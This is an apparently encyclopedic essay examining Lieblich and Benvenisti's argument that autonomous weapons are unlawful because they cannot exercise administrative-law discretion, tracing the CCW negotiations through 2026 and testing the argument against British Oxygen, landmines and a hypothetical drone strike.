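# Lieblich and Benvenisti on the duty to exercise discretion in war and the legality of autonomous weapons

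## The chapter and the debate it entered

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue that a state acts unlawfully when it leaves the decision to attack people to such a weapon. Their premise is that a state waging a modern war exercises executive power over individuals, much as a ministry does when it rules on somebody's case. Whoever holds such power must exercise discretion, which means judging the particular case in light of the power's legal purpose and the interests of the people affected. An autonomous weapon follows rules that people wrote beforehand and, they argue, cannot exercise such discretion. They conclude that people must make the final targeting decision whenever human lives are at stake.

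On this view, a good safety record does not make an autonomous weapon lawful. Even if the weapon killed fewer civilians than a platoon of soldiers would, the state using it would still have failed to consider the people it killed. Lieblich and Benvenisti write in the chapter's abstract that machines will be incapable of "true" discretion "at least in the foreseeable future", which leaves room for a different answer about later machines. They find the problem most acute in asymmetric conflicts that put civilians at risk, typically those between a state's army and an armed group. They extend the argument to attacks on enemy combatants more tentatively, with the word "arguably".

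### The authors and the history of the text

Eliav Lieblich was teaching at the Radzyner Law School in Herzliya, Israel, when he wrote the chapter, and joined Tel Aviv University's law faculty later in 2016. He works mainly on the law governing the use of force. Eyal Benvenisti, then at Tel Aviv, is now emeritus Whewell Professor of International Law at Cambridge, according to the Institut de Droit International's profile *Eyal Benvenisti*. His earlier work includes a 2013 article on the duties governments owe to foreigners affected by their decisions. The two later wrote a book on military occupation, where an army most clearly has to govern a population, and their chapter applies a similar idea to combat.

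They first presented the argument in Florence on 25 April 2014, at a European University Institute conference on autonomous weapons. Lieblich (2024) lists the talk in his curriculum vitae as "A Regulatory Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems". A working paper, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, followed in September (Lieblich and Benvenisti 2014). According to its abstract, it relied on two principles, the duty to exercise discretion before acting and the right to due process, and applied them mainly to wars against armed groups in failing states. Cambridge University Press published the chapter online on 5 August 2016. It appears on pages 245 to 283 of *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy*, edited by Nehal Bhuta and four colleagues. By then Lieblich and Benvenisti had put discretion first, taken up the case of enemy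 combatants, and changed the title from one describing an approach to the problem to one stating that the weapons are unlawful.

Lieblich had already presented the argument to diplomats. On 14 April 2016 he spoke in Geneva at the third meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (UNODA, 2016), held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 94 countries in attendance. Her *Report on Activities* (2016) places Lieblich in a session on human rights and ethics with Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

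The Geneva talk condenses the chapter into nine pages and is free to read, while the publisher charges for the chapter. The talk also draws on *Robot Warfare and the Problem of Bound Discretion* (2016), an article that Lieblich and Benvenisti wrote in Hebrew for Tel Aviv University's law review. They use "bound discretion" to mean discretion that an authority has fixed in advance, so that it no longer considers the particular case. The talk was published in 2017 in a collection of the expert opinions from the meeting, according to Tel Aviv University's page *Prof. Eliav Lieblich*.

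### What people were arguing about

The public debate was then less than four years old. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017) date its start to November 2012, when two documents came out. One was the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The other was *Losing Humanity*, a report in which the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of that report, and the Geneva meetings began in 2014.

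Lieblich and Benvenisti open their chapter with the directive, which they read as a "de facto moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, though one that senior officials could waive through special procedures. They infer from the Pentagon's caution that the weapons were a realistic prospect. Anderson and Waxman instead read the directive as routine guidance from a department that regards more automation, up to and including autonomy, as a legitimate aim. The American delegation in Geneva was closer to their view. According to Wareham, it told the meeting that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons. The chapter's legal argument does not depend on which reading is right.

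Hardly anyone in 2016 thought that autonomous weapons already existed. At least sixteen states, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom, told the Geneva meeting that no such weapons existed. But Anderson and Waxman noted that some people would already call missile defences such as the American Patriot and Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome autonomous. Militaries generally used these systems against other machines, in places where few civilians were at risk, and operators could override them. No weapon could yet judge for itself whether a person was a civilian. The two sides were therefore arguing largely about hypothetical weapons, which accounts for much of what Lieblich and Benvenisti disliked in the debate.

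By the end of the meeting, 14 states supported a ban. Many delegations and campaigners spoke of keeping "meaningful human control" over weapons but disagreed about what it meant, while the United States preferred its own phrase about human judgment. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) told the delegates that neither phrase was self-explanatory and suggested using administrative law to define them.

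### The law of war and administrative law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs the conduct of armed conflict, and three of its rules come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, so a gunner may fire on an enemy tank but not on the civilian bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack that would probably do civilians excessive harm compared with the expected military advantage, so a commander may not flatten an inhabited apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof. The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians. If a bomb would destroy a bridge just as well at night, when nobody is crossing, the attacker should wait until then. The treaty article on precautions, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions,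 opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and Lieblich and Benvenisti connect their own argument to those words.

These three rules apply to the use of weapons. The tests for outlawing a weapon altogether are different and much harder to meet. Anderson and Waxman list them: the weapon must be indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering by nature, or have harmful effects that nobody can control, as a released virus would. They do not think autonomy alone meets any of these tests. In their view, whether using an autonomous weapon is legal depends on where it is used. Two autonomous aircraft fighting over the open ocean would raise hardly any problem of distinction, because no civilians are there, but the same degree of autonomy in a crowded city might well be illegal. They add that a military could set a machine to follow stricter limits than the law demands,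 for instance never to fire when it detects a civilian.

Other lawyers still defend this position. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how a military may deploy autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. If that is correct, anyone who thinks the weapons are unlawful as a class needs another source of law.

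Lieblich and Benvenisti draw on administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions affecting individuals. An official deciding on a disability pension, for example, has to stay within the powers the legislature granted, consider the facts of the application and ignore what is irrelevant. If the official refuses every applicant under a certain age without opening the files, a court can set the refusals aside, even if most of those applicants would have failed anyway. This matters for autonomous weapons because it makes the way an authority reaches a decision a legal question separate from whether the decision was a good one. Lieblich concedes that humanitarian law does not refer directly to principles of administrative law, so he and Benvenisti have to argue for applying them.

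### Consequentialists and deontologists

Lieblich and Benvenisti thought the effort worthwhile because the existing debate seemed to them to be repeating itself without progress. In both the chapter and the talk, they divide the arguments roughly into two camps. Consequentialists judge the weapons by their results. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, object to a machine deciding to kill even if it would kill fewer people. Lieblich and Benvenisti acknowledge at the start of the chapter that most writers stand somewhere between these extremes, and that people who object on principle usually doubt the technology too.

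People who judge autonomous weapons by their results may support or oppose them. Supporters expect machines to do better than soldiers, who panic, hate, make mistakes and are sometimes cruel. Anderson and Waxman cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. The United States was asked for drones. Anderson and Waxman argue that a quicker system leaves less time for a civilian to wander into the target area between identification and attack. Opponents reply that machines will not be able to comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality in the foreseeable future. Human Rights Watch went further in *Losing Humanity*, declaring that fully autonomous robots appeared "incapable of abiding by key principles of international humanitarian law". Opponents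 also argue that replacing soldiers with machines removes human compassion from the fighting.

Lieblich complains that none of this can produce an objection of principle. Anyone can answer a forecast that machines will fail with a forecast that they will improve, and a story of a merciful soldier with a story of a massacre. He cites a 2012 article by Anderson and Waxman in connection with such optimism about technology. They give the same reply in their 2017 chapter, arguing that research on autonomous decision-making was only a couple of decades old and that nobody had a solid basis for saying what machines would never do. The Geneva delegates had heard a version of it earlier in the week that Lieblich spoke, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, asked "What if technology improves?" and then mentioned self-driving cars that avoid pedestrians (*Statement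 at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2016).

This is a fair criticism of people who use predictions to support a permanent ban. It is much weaker against Anderson and Waxman, who want lawyers to review each weapon for each setting and are therefore content for the answer to change with the evidence. Lieblich and Benvenisti's own argument also depends on forecasts more than their complaint suggests. Their conclusion holds only while machines lack what they call metacognition, the ability to monitor and revise one's own reasoning, and how long machines will lack it is a matter of prediction.

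The deontologists avoid the forecasting problem because they would object even to a flawless machine. Acheson (2016) reports in *Out from the shadows* that, on the morning Lieblich spoke, Heyns told the meeting that targeting by autonomous weapons reduces human beings to zeroes and ones in a computer. One of Lieblich's two replies to arguments of this kind is that, if a machine would spare more civilians, a strict deontologist has to prefer the larger number of deaths merely because a person did the killing. Anderson and Waxman make the same point. They accept that a machine's decision to kill may diminish the dignity of the person killed, but think that at some stage saving lives must take priority over dignity. They also find the position hard to argue with, because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not accept".

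That judgment is too hasty for some objections that disregard results. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do, and bases its objection on the law itself. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier may choose to hold fire. People can dispute how often soldiers do this, or how much it matters, without sharing a moral intuition. Lieblich and Benvenisti want a similar kind of argument, grounded in law and not dependent on how well the machines perform on any one day. This exposes them to a milder form of their own objection, because the duty they propose would also restrain a state whose machines performed well.

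Lieblich's other reply to the deontologists is that their appeals to dignity, justice and due process take for granted that these ideas apply in war, when "traditionally, justice and due process were foreign to the idea of war". His example is the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that automated killing denies its victims due process. In a passage that Lieblich quotes, Asaro defines due process as essentially a person's right to challenge the rules, to dispute whether they fit the case, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". A defendant in court has that right, but enemy soldiers asleep in a barracks never have, and the law has long allowed an attacker to bomb them without hearing from them first. Lieblich does not think Asaro is wrong to want due process in war, only that he needs to show why it should apply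 there.

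## Why administrative law would apply in war

Lieblich's own reason for bringing due process into war begins with how war has changed. In Geneva he described an older view of war as a violent struggle between collectives, in which everyone on the other side was an enemy. His example is the Lieber Code, the Union's 1863 instructions to its armies in the American Civil War. Article 21 treats the citizen of a hostile country as an enemy who has to bear the hardships of the war. Under that view, a shopkeeper in a besieged town suffered because her country was at war, and no enemy officer had to consider her individual case. If war still worked like that, it would make little sense to complain that an autonomous weapon denied her due process.

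The code was milder than this suggests. In the next article its drafter, the jurist Francis Lieber, wrote that armies had come to distinguish the private individual from the hostile country and should spare unarmed citizens as far as the war allowed. But a general order to spare civilians is less demanding than a duty to judge each person's case, and the argument depends only on that duty being new.

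### Duties to foreign civilians

Lieblich thinks the older view may have been tenable when most wars were between states of similar strength. He argues that most wars today are between states and armed groups, often in failing states, and he expected armies to use autonomous weapons there. A village where an armed group hides may have no government that can protect it or answer for what happens to it. The foreign army decides whether the villagers live and may be the only body able to protect them. He concludes that the army's state owes them duties directly. He calls these duties "diagonal" because they run from a state to individuals in another country, whereas ordinary international duties run between states and administrative duties usually run from a state to the people it governs.

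This reasoning fits some wars better than others. Russia's war against Ukraine, where *Programmed to Obey* notes reports of military AI, is between two states. Ukrainian civilians have a functioning government to defend them, so the gap in protection is much smaller than in a failing state. If the duties came only from that gap, they would be weak in one of the wars where autonomy in weapons matters most. Lieblich and Benvenisti therefore need a more general account of why power over foreigners brings duties towards them, and two of Benvenisti's 2013 articles supply most of it.

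*War Is Governance*, which Benvenisti wrote with Amichai Cohen, explains the laws of war as a solution to a problem of delegation. Citizens delegate the conduct of a war to a government, which delegates it to generals, who delegate it to soldiers, and nobody can fully monitor the people below them. International rules help those above to control them. A ban on looting, for example, helps a general keep troops focused on fighting. This supports treating a battlefield decision as an official act under delegated power. But the governance described is mostly a state's control of its own army, which does not establish that the army owes anything to the people it attacks.

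In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti argues that governments must take into account the interests of foreigners, who have no vote but are constantly affected by their decisions. A government planning a dam should consider the farmers downstream across the border, though it may still give its own citizens priority. Lieblich and Benvenisti want a similar duty in war, which would require considering people without guaranteeing them a result. This duty is also the least settled part of the premise. Lieblich himself calls it "emerging", and a state that accepts it for rivers and trade can still deny that it governs individual targeting decisions.

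### Constant care and arbitrary killing

Lieblich connects these ideas to law that states have already accepted, namely the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I. He finds it "reminiscent of" the administrative duty to exercise discretion and reads it as requiring an army to keep exercising discretion throughout the hostilities. An officer who approves a strike at noon would still have to think about the people near the target when the missile is ready at one o'clock.

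The treaty gives this reading some support. Care is not constant if it ends once somebody signs an order, and a later paragraph of Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. However, the duty of constant care can resemble the duty to exercise discretion without being the same duty. A military lawyer could agree that care must be continuous and say that the army takes it by testing the weapon, limiting where it flies and watching the area. Additional Protocol I also mainly governs wars between states, while Lieblich and Benvenisti are most concerned with wars against armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for humanitarian law, considers constant care a customary rule that binds parties in both kinds of war. For wars against armed groups, Lieblich and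 Benvenisti's argument therefore depends on the customary rule, and on that rule supporting their reading too.

Human rights law provides the other connection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily, and Lieblich argues that administrative law can help define "arbitrary" in an armed conflict. On his view, deciding by fixed rule without considering the individual case is arbitrary in itself. However, the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law determines what counts as arbitrary killing in combat. If so, an attack that complies with humanitarian law is not arbitrary, and appealing to human rights law adds nothing.

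*Programmed to Obey*, by the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, suggests a way round this. Some scholars already rely mainly on human rights law for privacy and data protection in war, because humanitarian law barely covers them. Shany and Shereshevsky think humanitarian law has equally little on how being killed by a machine affects human dignity, so human rights law could be the main source there too. They point to a 2019 comment on the right to life by the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member. The committee wrote that states should not put autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" into operation without first establishing that their use respects that right, but it left open whether any such weapon could meet this condition. Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that the right may yield to other considerations, including a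 machine's better record of complying with humanitarian law. Lieblich and Benvenisti could not easily accept that concession, since they want a duty that holds however well the machine performs.

Human rights treaties also bind a state only towards people within its jurisdiction. Lieblich argues that duties can begin before an attacker fully controls a territory. He cites a 2011 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Iraqis who died in British security operations in Basra were within Britain's jurisdiction. In 2021 the court refused to extend jurisdiction to the active fighting in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, but in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for military attacks in Ukraine. The 2025 judgment supports his view, at least in Europe.

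### The comparison with data-protection law

Lieblich also argues from consistency. He relies on a principle of equal moral worth, citing the philosopher David Luban, under which a state may not treat enemy civilians below a minimum standard by doing things to them that it would never do to its own. He then asks whether states would use autonomous weapons where their own citizens might be hurt, and suggests that some have already indicated that they would not. As evidence, he cites in a footnote Article 15(1) of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive (Directive 95/46), which gave every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

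The directive does not support such a broad claim. Article 15(1) covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work, and the footnote's quotation omits this limit. Article 15(2) allowed fully automated decisions in connection with a contract, under certain conditions, or where a law authorised them and safeguarded the person's interests. Most importantly, Article 3(2) excluded defence, public security and state security from the directive, so a French citizen could not have invoked Article 15 against the French army. The right also did not depend on citizenship, which makes it a poor example of a protection that states reserve for their own citizens.

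The directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 keeps the right and allows exceptions for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent. National defence remains outside the regulation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly, holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Legislators have since moved to loosen the rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with rules that allow most fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which such decisions are lawful. Under the proposal, a company could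 automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

There is still a moral argument, because the exceptions generally come with a remedy. A bank that refuses a loan automatically may have to let the applicant explain herself and ask for an employee to review the decision. No one can offer that remedy to a person killed by a missile. A legislature that requires human review of a loan should find it hard to explain why killing requires less. But this shows only that states ought to accept a limit on automated killing. The consistency argument was supposed to show that they had already accepted one at home and would be breaking it abroad.

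### Enemy combatants

So far the argument has concerned civilians. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if every use of it would be unlawful, and that armies could use these weapons in deserts, at sea or in space, where only combatants are present. Under the traditional reading of humanitarian law, an army may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, whatever they are doing at the time, so there seems to be nothing to exercise discretion about.

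Lieblich admits that it sounds strange to speak of administrative duties to troops who are fighting the state. He replies that being dangerous does not by itself end a state's duties to a person, and gives the example of a known terrorist. The circulating text of the talk reads that the threat "does in and of itself negate" those duties, but this contradicts his argument, and the word "not" has evidently dropped out after "does".

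Lieblich and Benvenisti then consider why soldiers are legitimate targets. Drawing on philosophers such as Michael Walzer and Jeff McMahan, they give the usual moral justification, which is that soldiers are presumed to be threatening. They argue that if threat plays any part in the justification, even a strong presumption leaves some "kernel of discretion", because somebody must be able to notice when the presumption is wrong. This argument moves too quickly from the reason for a rule to its content. Speed limits exist because fast driving is dangerous, but a police officer need not ask whether a particular driver was endangering anyone. Lawmakers often choose a simple test so that people acting under pressure do not have to reconsider the reason for it.

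The argument is stronger for soldiers who are out of the fight. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on anyone who has surrendered or is helpless through wounds or sickness, so an attacker has to decide in each case whether the target is protected. Combatant status alone is therefore never quite enough to justify an attack, even in a desert with no civilians nearby.

Lieblich also relies on a dispute about whether attackers must capture people when they safely can. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army must, where it can, arrest civilians who take part in hostilities instead of killing them. ICRC guidance published in 2009 supported a similar restraint, and the American lawyer Ryan Goodman argued in 2013 for a duty to capture that also covers ordinary soldiers. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war, replied that humanitarian law contains no such duty. Schmitt's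 side has the better claim to describe current law. *Programmed to Obey* reports that influential states and commentators largely rejected the ICRC's guidance, and Lieblich allows that these challenges may still concern the law as it ought to be, which explains the "arguably" in the chapter's abstract.

His last, practical point is that battlefields without civilians are now too rare to matter much. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives reason to doubt this, reporting that more than 30 countries used defensive systems with some autonomy, mostly in fixed positions in unpopulated areas and against incoming munitions. Such places may be unusual in modern war, but they are where armies had chosen to rely on autonomy. Lieblich and Benvenisti's duty hardly applies to these systems, because an incoming shell has no interests to consider.

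In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These limits would protect soldiers as well as civilians, much as Lieblich and Benvenisti want, but the ICRC proposed them for a future treaty.

### The objection from existing law

Shany and Shereshevsky are useful critics of the premise because they too want people to keep control of targeting, mainly to preserve a soldier's freedom to hold fire. But they find it hard to say that, without a specific agreement, existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice has held that a weapon does not need specific authorisation to be legal, so a state can treat a weapon as permitted if no rule prohibits it.

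Shany and Shereshevsky consider applying the principle of humanity where the law is silent, but warn of two dangers in deriving concrete duties from such a general principle. States may ignore a duty they never agreed to, as many did with the ICRC's guidance. And if lawyers can reason from humanity, others will reason from military necessity, which is just as general. A government could use it to justify bombing an armed group's financial assets or blocking relief convoys. Shany and Shereshevsky think their proposal carries less of this risk because it builds on the structure of humanitarian law, while other attempts bring in principles from outside. Lieblich and Benvenisti bring in outside principles, and rely on the words "constant care" to connect them to humanitarian law.

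Domestic legal systems differ on whether administrative law applies in war. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, expressly excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". Israel's Supreme Court takes nearly the opposite view. In a 2004 case about army operations in Rafah, it repeated an earlier statement that every Israeli soldier carries the basic rules of Israeli administrative law in his pack, along with the laws of war. Lieblich and Benvenisti's premise that administrative law applies in combat would therefore surprise an Israeli military lawyer much less than an American one, and it is hard to present as a principle that legal systems generally share.

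Dickinson argues for a more modest use of administrative procedure in war, which attracts less resistance: inquiries, non-criminal discipline and institutional reform after an attack that may have broken the law. These measures can work where a prosecution would fail because no one intended the harm. Militaries in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain already have such procedures, which can be justified without a theory of what a state owes to foreigners. But they depend on officials being willing to use them, and they do nothing to protect victims before an attack.

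### What states accept

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. It keeps the 2012 version's wording on human judgment and requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each target. Dickinson called the 2012 version a temporary ban, much as Lieblich and Benvenisti did. That description does not fit the 2023 version, because commanders can exercise the required judgment when they decide to deploy a weapon.

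In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had by then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. The group's draft of 18 December 2025 (CCW GGE LAWS 2025) limited autonomous weapons to uses that comply with humanitarian law and referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One delegation wanted states to prohibit any system that does not allow for such control, according to *CCW Report vol 14 no 1* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

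The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. As the lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report sets out elements of a possible instrument and describes the weapons by what they can do "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the closing day, the chair distinguished between personnel picking out a particular enemy formation themselves and giving the machine a category of targets to choose from. Lieblich and Benvenisti similarly distinguish between judging a case and writing a rule, but the group used its distinction to settle which weapons the text covers, not which are lawful.

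Before the report was adopted, Turkey's delegate said, according to the same United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and said that the report could not bind it to that treaty's duties. Another delegation defended human control in a United Nations transcript by saying that courts must be able to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime. This familiar argument concerns the attacker's liability, and a named commander would satisfy it even if that commander never considered the person killed.

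Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, because all 128 parties had to consent, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs the weapons. Jurist attributes the block to both countries, while Stanciuc, in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), attributes it to Russia alone.

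Support for new law has nevertheless grown greatly since 2016, when 14 states wanted a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that Jurist describes as merely open to negotiating one. A state can ask for a treaty while believing that the weapons are already unlawful, since treaties often restate existing duties. But most governments at the conference maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. That is a reason to write new rules, but it is much weaker than Lieblich and Benvenisti's claim that current law already forbids such decisions. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

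## How an autonomous weapon fixes decisions in advance

Even if administrative law applies in war, Lieblich and Benvenisti still have to show that a state breaks it by using an autonomous weapon. They rely on the rule against fettering, which forbids an authority from binding its discretion in advance, because a legislature that gives an official a choice expects the official to make it. A pension official breaks this rule by refusing applicants without opening their files.

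Lieblich gives two justifications for the rule. The first is that an authority with power over a person owes it to her, out of respect for her as an individual, to consider her circumstances. The second is that officials decide better in the long run if they can keep adjusting. Nobody can foresee every case a rule will cover, so an authority that cannot depart from its rule will eventually apply it where it makes no sense. Lieblich adds that this is true even if a fixed rule happens to give a good result in a particular case.

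The argument about quality is the weaker support for Lieblich's conclusion, because people can measure quality. If a fixed rule made fewer mistakes over thousands of cases than officials using their judgement, that argument would favour the rule, and Lieblich would again have to rely on the competing forecasts he wanted to avoid. Only the argument about respect for the individual can support the claim that a good safety record does not make the weapon lawful.

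### What British Oxygen allows

Lieblich's authority for the rule itself is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The decision is more lenient than his use of it suggests. A 1966 Act said the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, but the Board had a rule against grants for items costing less than £25. The company argued that the Board could not bind itself in this way, and it lost on that point.

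Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy precise enough to call a rule. He had no objection as long as the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it did not have to hold an oral hearing. Officials had met this condition by carefully considering everything British Oxygen sent them. Viscount Dilhorne doubted that the condition was necessary. He thought it "somewhat pointless" to make the Board consider applications that its policy bound it to refuse, though people could still ask it to change the policy.

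An authority may therefore decide a great deal in advance. An instruction to attack mortar crews in a certain valley, unless civilians are within fifty metres, resembles the £25 rule: it is general and precise, and its makers may have had good reasons for it. Under Lord Reid's test, it becomes a fetter if nobody remains who could take account of something new. Soldiers under attack can communicate something new by raising a white flag, and engineers can program a weapon to recognise one. But engineers cannot program it to recognise circumstances that never occurred to them, which are the ones Lord Reid's condition exists to cover. An officer who watches the weapon's video and can call off the attack satisfies the condition, but nobody does if the weapon is out of contact.

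The comparison with grants has limits. British Oxygen could come back with a better argument, and Lord Reid noted that the minister might change his mind at any time. A gunner who has been killed can't try again, which is a reason for a stricter rule in war. But the Board had a real choice under the Act, and humanitarian law often gives an attacker no choice. Once a crew has clearly surrendered, the attacker must not fire, so no discretion is needed if a sensor detects the surrender correctly. The rule against fettering fits better where the attacker does have a choice, such as whether to kill soldiers who are lawful targets but pose little danger. Lieblich uses "discretion" both for judging whether the law forbids an attack and for choosing whether to carry out a lawful one.

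### The last moment before an attack

Lieblich reads constant care to mean that the duty to exercise discretion lasts "up to the last moment before pulling the trigger". If no person takes part after launch, the weapon itself would have to exercise discretion at that last moment. Assuming it cannot, people fixed its response when they wrote its program.

In a hypothetical case, an army launches a drone that can circle for an hour and dive on mortar crews. Enemy jamming soon cuts its radio link.

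| Time | What happens | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | Engineers program the drone to attack people standing beside a mortar | Engineers and procurement officials decide what counts as a target |
| 14:00 | A mortar in an orchard is shelling a road | The commander sees no civilians on recent images and approves an attack |
| 14:05 | The drone takes off | An operator sets a search area of one square kilometre and a limit of one hour |
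| 14:25 | The crew puts down its rifles and stands by the mortar with raised hands | The crew decides to surrender, and nobody on the other side knows |
| 14:31 | The drone's camera detects the mortar and four people, and the drone dives | Nobody decides anything |

In a second version, a gunner is badly wounded at 14:25 and two medics come to treat him. The drone's camera now detects six people beside a mortar.

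Better programming could save the crew in the first version. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some existing systems already do. The medics are harder to recognise, because from above they may look like two more gunners. An officer watching the video might wonder why the mortar had stopped firing and wait a minute, or might also fail to notice.

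Whether anyone broke the law depends on when the decision was made. Humanitarian law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, a principle that *Bombs, Bots* traces to a war crimes trial after the Second World War. At 14:00 the crew was shelling a road, so by that standard the commander did nothing wrong. *Bombs, Bots* adds that an autonomous weapon cannot act in the legal sense and only executes a process on somebody's behalf, much as a shell follows the path set by its gun. On this view, there is no further decision at 14:31 for the law to judge. Lieblich would agree that nobody decides at 14:31, but thinks the army owed the crew a further decision.

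The duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out to be unlawful is limited, because Article 57 does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent and requires attackers to verify targets only as far as is feasible. An army whose link to the weapon was jammed has a better defence than one that could have kept watching and chose not to.

### Shells and landmines

If a state may not fix a decision before the moment of impact, ordinary artillery fire would also be unlawful. Lieblich replies that the time between firing a shell and its landing is negligible, so the circumstances are very unlikely to change. A howitzer firing at the orchard at 14:05 would hit it within about a minute, leaving the crew there almost no time to surrender. He also says that autonomous weapons, unlike shells, "presume to exercise discretion". But the crew in the orchard is in the same position whatever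 the weapon appears to do, so his reply depends mainly on the delay being short.

Cruise missiles are a harder comparison, because some fly for more than an hour towards fixed coordinates. A school bus could park beside the target in that time, yet lawyers do not generally consider cruise missiles unlawful because of this risk. Lieblich could answer that the attacker must keep watching and be able to divert the missile, or that a bunker's surroundings change more slowly than a mortar crew's behaviour. Either answer would make legality depend on the length of the gap between the decision to attack and the impact, and on what can change during it. Autonomy would then matter only because it tends to lengthen that gap.

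A landmine laid in the orchard at 14:05 might kill a gunner that evening or a farmer the following spring. Lieblich accepts the comparison between mines and autonomous weapons, and suggests that mines are perhaps indiscriminate because they bind discretion. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, a chapter in the same volume as Lieblich and Benvenisti's, Corn (2016) explains the objection to mines differently. He compares them with the Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a warship. Neither weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian, but hardly anything except an attacking missile flies low and fast towards a warship, while anybody may step on a mine. Corn's explanation fits what states have done. Many joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States stayed out and kept mines that destroy themselves after a fairly short time. A state that believed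 binding discretion was already unlawful could not have kept even these self-destructing mines.

Lieblich also argues that a reasonable commander restricts her use of mines because she knows they are "dumb." A sophisticated weapon seems to exercise discretion, so she is more inclined to rely on it and stop exercising her own. This is a plausible prediction about how commanders will behave, but an army could respond by training them better or limiting what they may delegate.

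### The programmer and the commander

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that people still exercise discretion, but earlier. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe how this could work for proportionality. Before launch, a person sets the greatest expected harm to civilians that the weapon may accept for each kind of target. They suggest that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to set the limit for an enemy tank at one civilian. If destroying the tank would not justify that much harm, the commander would not use the weapon. More advanced weapons could raise the limit themselves when they found a concentration of tanks, or lower it for a tank driving away from the front.

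Lieblich thinks the appeal to programmers concedes his point, because discretion exercised a year ago is not discretion in real time. *British Oxygen* suggests the more moderate reply that programmers may write the policy but are not there when something new happens. Schmitt and Thurnher partly answer this, since they also imagine operators changing the settings by radio during a mission, for instance after reports that displaced civilians have entered the area.

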